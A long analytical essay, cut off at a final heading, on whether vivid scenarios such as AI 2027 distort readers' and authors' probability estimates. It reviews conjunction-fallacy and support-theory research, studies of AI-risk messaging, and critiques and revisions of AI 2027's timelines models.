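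Results were less consistent for a second character, James, the rebellious son of a musician and a painter. Participants estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. With no other categories, they made the error only for the phrase with "and". With one other category they didn't make it, and with five they made it for both phrases.

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test twenty years later with 1,032 people and no other categories. They published their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. For Linda, the average estimates were 10 bank tellers, 19 feminist bank tellers when the wording used "and", and 20 when it used "and are". This counts against Hertwig's explanation, because the clearer phrase made no difference. It also fits poorly with Kahneman's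 suggestion that people avoid the error with the clearer phrase when they see only one category.

The description of James produced no error in the new study. People estimated 18 Republicans and about 15 Republican artists, whichever phrase they saw. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James was less convincing as an artist than Linda was as a feminist, since people estimated 36 artists and 58 feminists. It was also less surprising for James to be a Republican than for Linda to be a bank teller. An added detail seems to produce the error only when it fits the rest of the description well and the claim it is added to is unlikely.

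The basic Linda result has been repeated in separate groups. More than 2,000 people answered the question for *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building computer models of individual people. On a scale from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable), the average was 2.4 for the bank teller and 3.4 for the feminist bank teller, and a second wave of questions gave nearly the same result. However, the scale used words such as "somewhat probable", so people may still have been judging plausibility rather than probability.

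### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

Imagining the events in a story may be enough to make them seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people thought a candidate more likely to win if they had imagined his victory. Neither group had learned anything about the election, so this change can't be defended as a forecaster might defend changing an estimate after learning about Poland.

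Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. In a 1991 review of such experiments, Derek Koehler concluded that people become more confident in a possibility when a task makes them temporarily treat it as true. Someone who has to explain why Carter won looks for his strengths and interprets ambiguous facts in his favour, and she still sees the election that way after the task ends. Asking people to explain a different outcome can reduce or reverse the effect, which suggests that it comes from considering only one possibility.

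Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to imagine. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining having the disease made the first group rate their chance of catching it higher and the second group rate theirs lower. A confusing story about a real danger could therefore lead readers to underestimate the danger.

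### Breaking an event into parts

Koehler and Tversky later developed support theory, published in 1994, which describes how judgements change when someone spells out what an event includes. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the support for both:

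P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways A could happen usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the possibilities more vivid. Suppose A has a support of 2 and everything else has a support of 8, so A gets a probability of 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If a list raises A's support to 3, its probability rises to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. But if someone also lists the alternatives and raises their support from 8 to 12, A's probability returns to 3 ÷ 15, or 20%.

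Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes, and the students put the chance at 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. The list brought them closer to the truth, since more than 90% of American deaths are natural. But a list of accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes also raised their estimate for unnatural deaths, from 32% to 53%, which was further from the truth. A list makes an estimate more accurate only if people had been underestimating the event.

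This differs from the conjunction fallacy. "Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" describes exactly the same deaths as "a natural cause", so both should get the same probability. Adding an invasion of Poland to a diplomatic break describes fewer futures, so the probability should fall. A long scenario can cause both errors. Readers may overestimate the probability of its exact path, and they may also raise their estimate of the general outcome because they can now picture one way of reaching it.

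Later experiments found that listing unusual cases, such as rare diseases, can lower people's estimate of how likely the whole category is, even when the list ends with "or any other disease". People seem to judge the category by the unlikely examples listed.

### What scenarios did to Tetlock's experts

Scenario consultants often claim that imagining several futures cures overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tested this claim and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked people who predict politics for a living to work through a range of scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and afterwards.

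The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open* on Bet On It. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Support theory predicts this kind of result, because each outcome gains support while the expert thinks about it and the others don't lose enough to make up for it.

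The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, which would have been wrong however history turned out. In 1995, Quebec voted against independence by only about one percentage point. If slightly more people had voted for it, experts who had taken a break-up seriously might have looked wise.

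The scenarios most misled the experts who were usually better forecasters. Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas. As the economist Jason Collins notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes normally gave probabilities that better matched how often events occurred, and were better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. In the scenario exercise, however, foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. A specialist can probably think of more reasons why Alberta might leave Canada, and a fox is more willing to take them seriously. Hedgehogs made smaller errors in this exercise because they dismissed strange possibilities.

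### What happened when forecasters trained with scenarios

A later trial, published in 2014, gave a more favourable result. Tetlock and Mellers helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The project's researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training in scenarios, training in probability, or no training, then scored their predictions of real political and economic events.

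Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year and that both kinds improved accuracy by around 10%. The project measured accuracy with Brier scores, which are based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to an event that then occurs, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, so a 10% improvement might lower a forecaster's average from 0.20 to 0.18.

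The scenario training differed from reading a story because it taught people to question their assumptions, identify what was driving events, and consider both the best and worst cases. It also told them to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do. That rule may explain why the training helped and Tetlock's exercise did harm, although the trial did not test the rule separately. The tournament's questions also had clear deadlines and were narrower than Tetlock's questions about the future of Canada.

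The probability training taught people to begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. Collins reports that the best forecasters tended to do this before considering what was special about a particular case. A scenario encourages the opposite order because the reader learns the details of the case first.

### When is the effect large, and when is it small?

The way someone asks for an estimate can make a great difference. Tversky and Kahneman put several versions of the health survey question to students without statistical training, asking how many men had had heart attacks, and how many both were over 55 and had had heart attacks:

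| How the researchers asked | Students who gave the combination a higher number |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after asking what percentage were over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after asking how many were over 55 | 11% |

Counting people makes it easier to see that the men over 55 with heart attacks are a smaller group inside a larger one. But these students saw both questions, and Mellers and colleagues found that people can still make the error with counts when they see only one.

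Expertise gives only limited protection against this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung or another condition. On average, 91% of their direct comparisons broke the conjunction rule, typically because adding a common symptom to a rare one made the combination seem more likely than the rare symptom alone. Statistical training helped in the plainest versions of the Linda problem, where only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. Training made no difference when people saw the bank teller and the feminist bank teller in separate lists.

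People also do better when they are paid for correct answers or can consult each other. Charness, Karni and Levin found in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* that small payments reduced the error and that consultation reduced it greatly, especially in groups of three. Across the research as a whole, payment helps more modestly, with about 55% of answers correct with it and 45% without.

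Thinking aloud has had mixed results. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports an experiment with 76 adults in which it reduced errors about people's characters but not about drawing coloured poker chips. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's study, it hardly helped with the Linda problem unless the students had first judged how typical she was.

Someone who reads a long scenario on its own is in most of the conditions that lead people to overestimate how likely a detailed story is. She sees only the detailed version, it offers causes she might not have thought of, and nobody asks her to estimate how likely the other outcomes are. But a long story also gives her more chances to notice a step she doesn't believe. The classic experiments used descriptions of a few sentences, so they don't show which effect is stronger over dozens of pages.

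## Do AI scenarios mislead their readers and authors?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how reading *AI 2027* changes people's beliefs. A video about the scenario by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had 8.9 million views by December 2025. ChanaMessinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, admitted that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed their behaviour. People watched 29% of it on average, so many presumably never reached the end.

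In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 AI researchers whether they had read *AI 2027* and how it compared with their own expectations. The answers could show who agreed with the scenario, but not whether reading it had changed anyone's mind.

The closest studies tested the effects of short stories, written arguments, stated dates or a public talk. Some measured concern and others measured probability, and one can change without the other. Someone who learns that an illness is more painful than she thought should be more concerned about it, but she has no new reason to expect to catch it.

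### Effects on concern

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read one short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that described the problem with statistics. People rated their concern before and after reading. Both versions raised concern, but the one about a single victim raised it more.

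This looks like a bias, since a harm to thousands of people is worse than the same harm to one of them. The effect was small, at 0.06 on the researchers' measure of concern. Vividness statistically accounted for 0.04 of that, but the researchers did not assign vividness at random, and being more worried by a story may have led people to rate it as more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The rest came from news reports.

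A story might also raise concern more than an argument does. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read either a story about humans gradually losing control of AI or one of three arguments, then asked whether the text had made them more concerned. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), the story averaged 1.88 and the arguments between 1.24 and 1.52. With only 25 people per text, differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). People also spent longer on the story, and asking them directly whether a text made them more concerned probably encourages them to say yes.

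*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and better controlled experiments on two other risks, cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). One group wrote a story about how the risk would affect their own lives, with an AI suggesting what came next. A second group read an expert's story about the same risk, and a third used the AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much further the first group moved than each of the others, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

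| What changed | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policies | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing the story made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but changed what people wanted the government to do much more for one risk than for the other. So we can't infer that readers of a gripping AI scenario will support its policies.

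A frightening date may have even less effect. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a group that read that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Earlier dates generally worried people no more than later ones, and UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible. The texts gave a date and some expert predictions but no chain of events, so the experiment does little to show what a scenario adds.

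Critics also worry that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. The University of Zurich describes three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Those participants remained just as worried about present problems such as discrimination and job loss.

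### Effects on probability

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated the chance again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

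One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was presented as a case that AI might threaten humanity, but it only gave reasons to think AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it the third most compelling. One participant called an argument compelling (4 out of 5) and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People also gave much lower probabilities when they chose from ranges on buttons. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy", and much of the change in people's estimates may be noise.

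In a smaller pilot, a researcher worked with 42 people from an online group that is well informed about AI. About half of them, chosen at random, first had to imagine being the American president during a crisis. China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, China is about to give it control of the military, and advisers want an immediate strike. Of those who read this, 38% ordered the strike. Everyone estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries within 100 years:

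| Event | Without the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The story was about conflict, but it seems to have made readers think cooperation was more likely. Perhaps they thought that such an obvious danger would push the two governments towards a deal. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, so chance alone would rarely produce the pattern. Still, with about 21 people in each group, one person switching from 0% to 100% would move a group's average by about five points. The researcher also didn't ask how likely the crisis itself was, which is the estimate we might expect a scenario to inflate.

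A much bigger shift followed a talk at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

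The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven wide ranges, and 70% is the middle of the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the audience moved up, 7% moved down, and the rest stayed in the same range. Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
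| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour on the subject. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

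All of these texts were much shorter than a 70-page scenario. The results make it likely that a story can raise concern, at least for a while, but they are too weak and mixed to show that *AI 2027* makes its readers overestimate the chance of a takeover.

### What writing a scenario does to its authors

Authors spend far longer imagining a scenario than readers do. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project admits that a writer can come away with "illusory confidence", surer of a view but still confused about parts of the story. It thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring too much on one scenario. It also mentions the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine. A writer who has worked out one future in detail finds it easier to picture than futures nobody has written about.

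This fits the earlier experiments in which people who had to explain an outcome became more confident in it. It is hard to know how much writing *AI 2027* made its authors more confident in the scenario, because they also learned about AI while writing it. They did not become fixed on its date, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI soon moved later, but people can change a story's dates and still be too attached to its plot.

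Writing a scenario can also expose mistakes. While drafting *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. The writers then realised that the two countries would need technology to check each other's compliance, and that much of it did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

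That improves the plan. But anyone who had overlooked the problem should now think a reliable treaty is less likely, since it depends on a crash programme succeeding. A writer may instead feel that the treaty is more likely, because the repaired story reads more smoothly. Careful work on a scenario could therefore make its writer overconfident even when every correction is right.

### Do the safeguards work?

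The AI Futures Project suggests using footnotes and other supplementary material to show readers which parts of a scenario are uncertain and which matter most. These help only the people who read them, as newspapers' confusion over the year in the title showed.

Printing objections beside a claim might do more. In the first poll by AI Impacts, each argument for AI risk came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on the whole. This is weak evidence, because the polls used separate groups and the first had only 40 people. It is also unclear whether people weighed the counterarguments or just reacted to seeing some. If a bad objection lowers estimates as much as a good one, printing objections makes readers more doubtful without making them more accurate.

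Outside reviewers are the second safeguard. Even Gary Marcus, who later attacked *AI 2027*, commented on a draft. Reviewers are well placed to find a step that can't work, such as copying a file in two hours when it is too large to copy that fast. They are less likely to notice that a story has made its outcome seem more probable to everyone, because they have read the same story. An author could ask them to write down probabilities for the main events before reading the draft, then publish those numbers with the scenario.

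The group's third safeguard is to write many scenarios. That should make an author less attached to one path, but it could also make every path seem likelier, as it did for Tetlock's experts, unless the author has to assign probabilities that add up to 100%. The scenarios also have to differ on the points that are in doubt. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow the same history until October 2027, so comparing them won't make anyone question whether AI will be automating research by then. The AI Futures Project also wants to vary the starting conditions, which would be a better test.

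### A biased story can make an estimate more accurate

In February 2026, Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that it described unemployment of 10.2% and a 38% fall in the S&P 500 after AI had replaced many office workers. Real share prices fell the week the essay was published, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it was partly responsible. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, complained that such documents, including *AI 2027*, have a power that "is not good for the world".

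The fall in prices doesn't show that the essay misled anyone. If it raised an investor's estimate of the probability of a 38% loss by two percentage points, she should value her shares about 0.8% lower (0.02 × 38%). Whether she made a mistake depends on whether her old estimate was too low.

A bias pushes estimates in one direction regardless of the evidence, whereas an error is the gap between an estimate and what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some event, and a vivid story adds ten points to everyone's estimate:

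| Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 15% | 25% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 40% | 50% | 20 points | 30 points |

The story biases all three readers in the same way, but this makes the first reader's estimate more accurate and the third's less accurate. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so pushing readers to expect faster progress may have improved many readers' estimates. That doesn't show that pushing them to think a takeover more likely also improved their estimates.

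Measuring how much the event shifted the Harvard audience's estimates doesn't show whether it made them more accurate. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar question was about 16%, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. If the researchers were roughly right, the audience was already far too worried and the event made it slightly more so, but if Soares was right, the event moved the audience closer to the truth.

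Even a reader whose estimate becomes more accurate after reading a scenario has little reason to trust scenarios as a guide. If vividness raised her estimate of a danger from 5% to 15%, an equally vivid story about an imaginary danger would have done the same. Scenarios are useful only if they raise readers' estimates more for events that happen than for events that don't.

### An experiment that would settle it

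Researchers could test this by randomly giving people one of four texts about the next year or two of AI:

| Text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | A list of events and dates |
| Causal outline | The same events, with the cause of each and the evidence for it, in plain prose |
| Full narrative | Everything in the outline, told through characters and scenes |
| Rival narratives | The full narrative and an equally detailed one in which AI progress stalls |

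Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of causes and evidence. Comparing the outline group with the full-narrative group would show the effect of storytelling, if both texts contain the same evidence. The last group would show whether a second story offsets the effect of the first or just makes everything seem more likely. A fifth group could read something unrelated, as in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, to show how much people change their answers just because they are asked twice.

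Everyone would estimate the chance of specific events before reading, straight afterwards and a month later. One question might be whether a leading AI company will report the theft of a model's weights by a given date. Some readers of a single narrative should get the story in which AI progress stalls. If each story raises estimates of whatever it depicts, storytelling has a bias. The researchers could then wait for the dates to pass and measure the error with Brier scores, where lower is better. Suppose people who read the outline give each event a 30% chance and people who read the narrative give it 40%:

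| Estimate | Score if 30% of the events happen | Score if 50% happen |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (outline) | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 40% (narrative) | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The same ten-point bias makes readers less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second.

The study would need to be large. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. They also need many events, and events in AI tend to happen or not happen together, because one slow year would delay most of them. Repeating the study in other years and on other subjects would help more than adding readers. Researchers could not score estimates of a takeover, so the study would only show how far stories distort estimates of the earlier steps.

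The same method would work for authors. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to write a scenario in which an event happens or one in which it doesn't, and give each finished scenario to another forecaster to read. Writer and reader would have the same text, so if the writers' forecasts moved further towards the scenario's ending than the readers' did, the difference would measure how much of the writers' confidence came from the writing.

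## Do the models behind a scenario support its dates?

*AI 2027* bases its dates partly on research. It came with five research supplements, which cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, the AIs' goals and security. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Two of the supplements contain simulations that produce dates, one for the automation of coding and one for the takeoff that follows.

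### From task lengths to a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when the leading company would have a superhuman coder. A company meets their definition if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every research engineer it employs, with each agent doing the coding part of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Humans can still decide which experiments to run.

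Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method uses an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% success rate on METR's 15-minute tasks. Time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since 2024. They settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

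They then had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic chose about six weeks. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work, but set a higher bar because METR's tasks are tidier. With 2,000 hours in a working year, going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16 doublings, or about six years at a steady 4.5 months each.

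The simulation adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release. In the simulation, progress also speeds up as AI starts to help with research. It runs thousands of times with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work. One gap is learning to work without automatic feedback. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also made estimates. The median dates were:

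| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | None given |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After considering factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Every version of the model had 2027 among the most likely years, but all three final medians were later.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

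In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed a starting date of March 2027 and asked what would follow, so their model can't support that date. For each milestone, they estimated how long humans would need to reach the next one without AI help or extra computing power, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Human-only time to next milestone | Median date | Date in story |
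|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best coders, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpass the best AI researchers | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

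If the speed-up rises smoothly from 5 to 25 while AIs do the four years of research between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, the work takes about five months. The model's median is slightly shorter because Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

It is hard to know whether the research would take humans four years, or whether the speed-up would be 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that coding would go about 100 times faster, then reduced this to 5 for research as a whole because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Their speed-up of 25 relied mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. For the last step, their 80% interval for the time humans alone would need ran from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence was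 correspondingly wide, from June 2027 to after 2100, so the model gives little support for the story's precise dates.

### A curve that reaches every level by a fixed date

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Titotal mainly criticized a curve that Lifland used in 45% of his simulations and Jurkovic in 40%. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

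If the first doubling takes T months and each one after it is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) ÷ a

months. The total never reaches T ÷ a, however many doublings there are. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, the limit is 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 passes every possible time horizon by December 2028.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months at a steady 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
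|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |

The minimal takeoff model has a similar limit when r is above 1. Such a curve can still be a fair approximation over a short period, but it makes the date depend surprisingly little on AI's current ability. Suppose the best AI in March 2025 could manage only tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds. It would need 36 extra doublings, yet it would reach Lifland's 10-year threshold after 45 months instead of 37. A Reddit user ran the full simulation from this starting point. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs without the curve took much longer, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

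Lifland and Jurkovic chose the curve because doublings had recently become faster, and because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one day to two. But titotal pointed out that a few fast doublings could be a blip or the start of a new steady rate, and nobody had measured how much easier the longer steps were. Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies were releasing finished models sooner. That counts against the curve, because it makes progress between releases look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

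METR had only 11 data points, which were too few to determine the right curve. In titotal's analysis, two curves fit them almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other reached only a few months.

### Checking the model against the past

Every run of the simulation also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development, so even the runs labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. Without these speed-ups, Lifland's median for the second method would have been about four years later.

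titotal checked this assumption by running the equation backwards, which implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, however, had estimated that AI tools were making research only 3–30% faster. With the speed-ups included, the central version of the faster-than-exponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

The second method relied on less data than readers might have thought. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. When titotal fitted the curve without assuming a maximum score, the result implied that AI had almost stopped improving. Lifland replied that this made no sense, because it would mean AI scores levelling off at around 0.5 when solutions scoring 1.0 already existed. He seems right, but his own maximum was still a judgement. He accepted that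 the supplement should have explained the adjustments more clearly.

The model did not produce the graph in the scenario itself, which showed time horizons rising steeply towards a superhuman coder in 2027. The graph's caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time, while the model used 10%. The graph also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest AI systems. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph with results from newer systems added, and Kokotajlo called one result consistent with the prediction, though it was too early to tell.

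A new result that fits this curve is weak evidence about the model, because the model did not generate the curve. After titotal complained, Lifland compared the curve with simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. He agreed that the curve did not represent them well, and apologised.

### How the team replied

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but still thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland argued that forecasters have to estimate important factors even without data, and that leaving them out is also a choice. He thought the argument for shrinking doubling times was strongest for very long tasks, since an AI that can do a century of work may need few new skills to do a millennium's worth. He also asked which model was better, which is a fair question for someone who has to choose a date, but the best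 available model may still be a poor one.

Lifland had already begun revising the model in May, after feedback from another reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest change was to take better account of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first method's median and 8 to the second's. Together, the changes moved the first median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second from December 2028 to March 2030. The revised methods still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

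In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in the original code. In their example, AI should have been multiplying the speed of research by 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the median about nine months too early. They also added a notice that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

### Later, then earlier

The team's forecasts lengthened during 2025, though progress had not slowed. By August, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had reached the end of 2029. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. The faster rate nearly matches the 4.5-month doubling time in the original model, but some forecasters had thought a much larger jump was possible.

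In December 2025 the team replaced both simulations with one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. It forecast an Automated Coder, meaning an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians for this milestone then came steadily closer:

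| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the April revision came from new measurements. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because recent models had kept up the fast trend (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). But he also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a steady four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

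The measurements were also becoming less useful. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

By August the team accepted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needed, and that disagreements about the trend's shape could lead to vastly different predictions. These were much the same problems titotal had raised. The team added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

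The uplift method is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that in August AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the uplift in August was 4, as an Anthropic staff survey suggested, the date becomes September 2027. If it was 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated it, the date becomes May 2029.

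All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, so the methods' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### The surprise of November 2026

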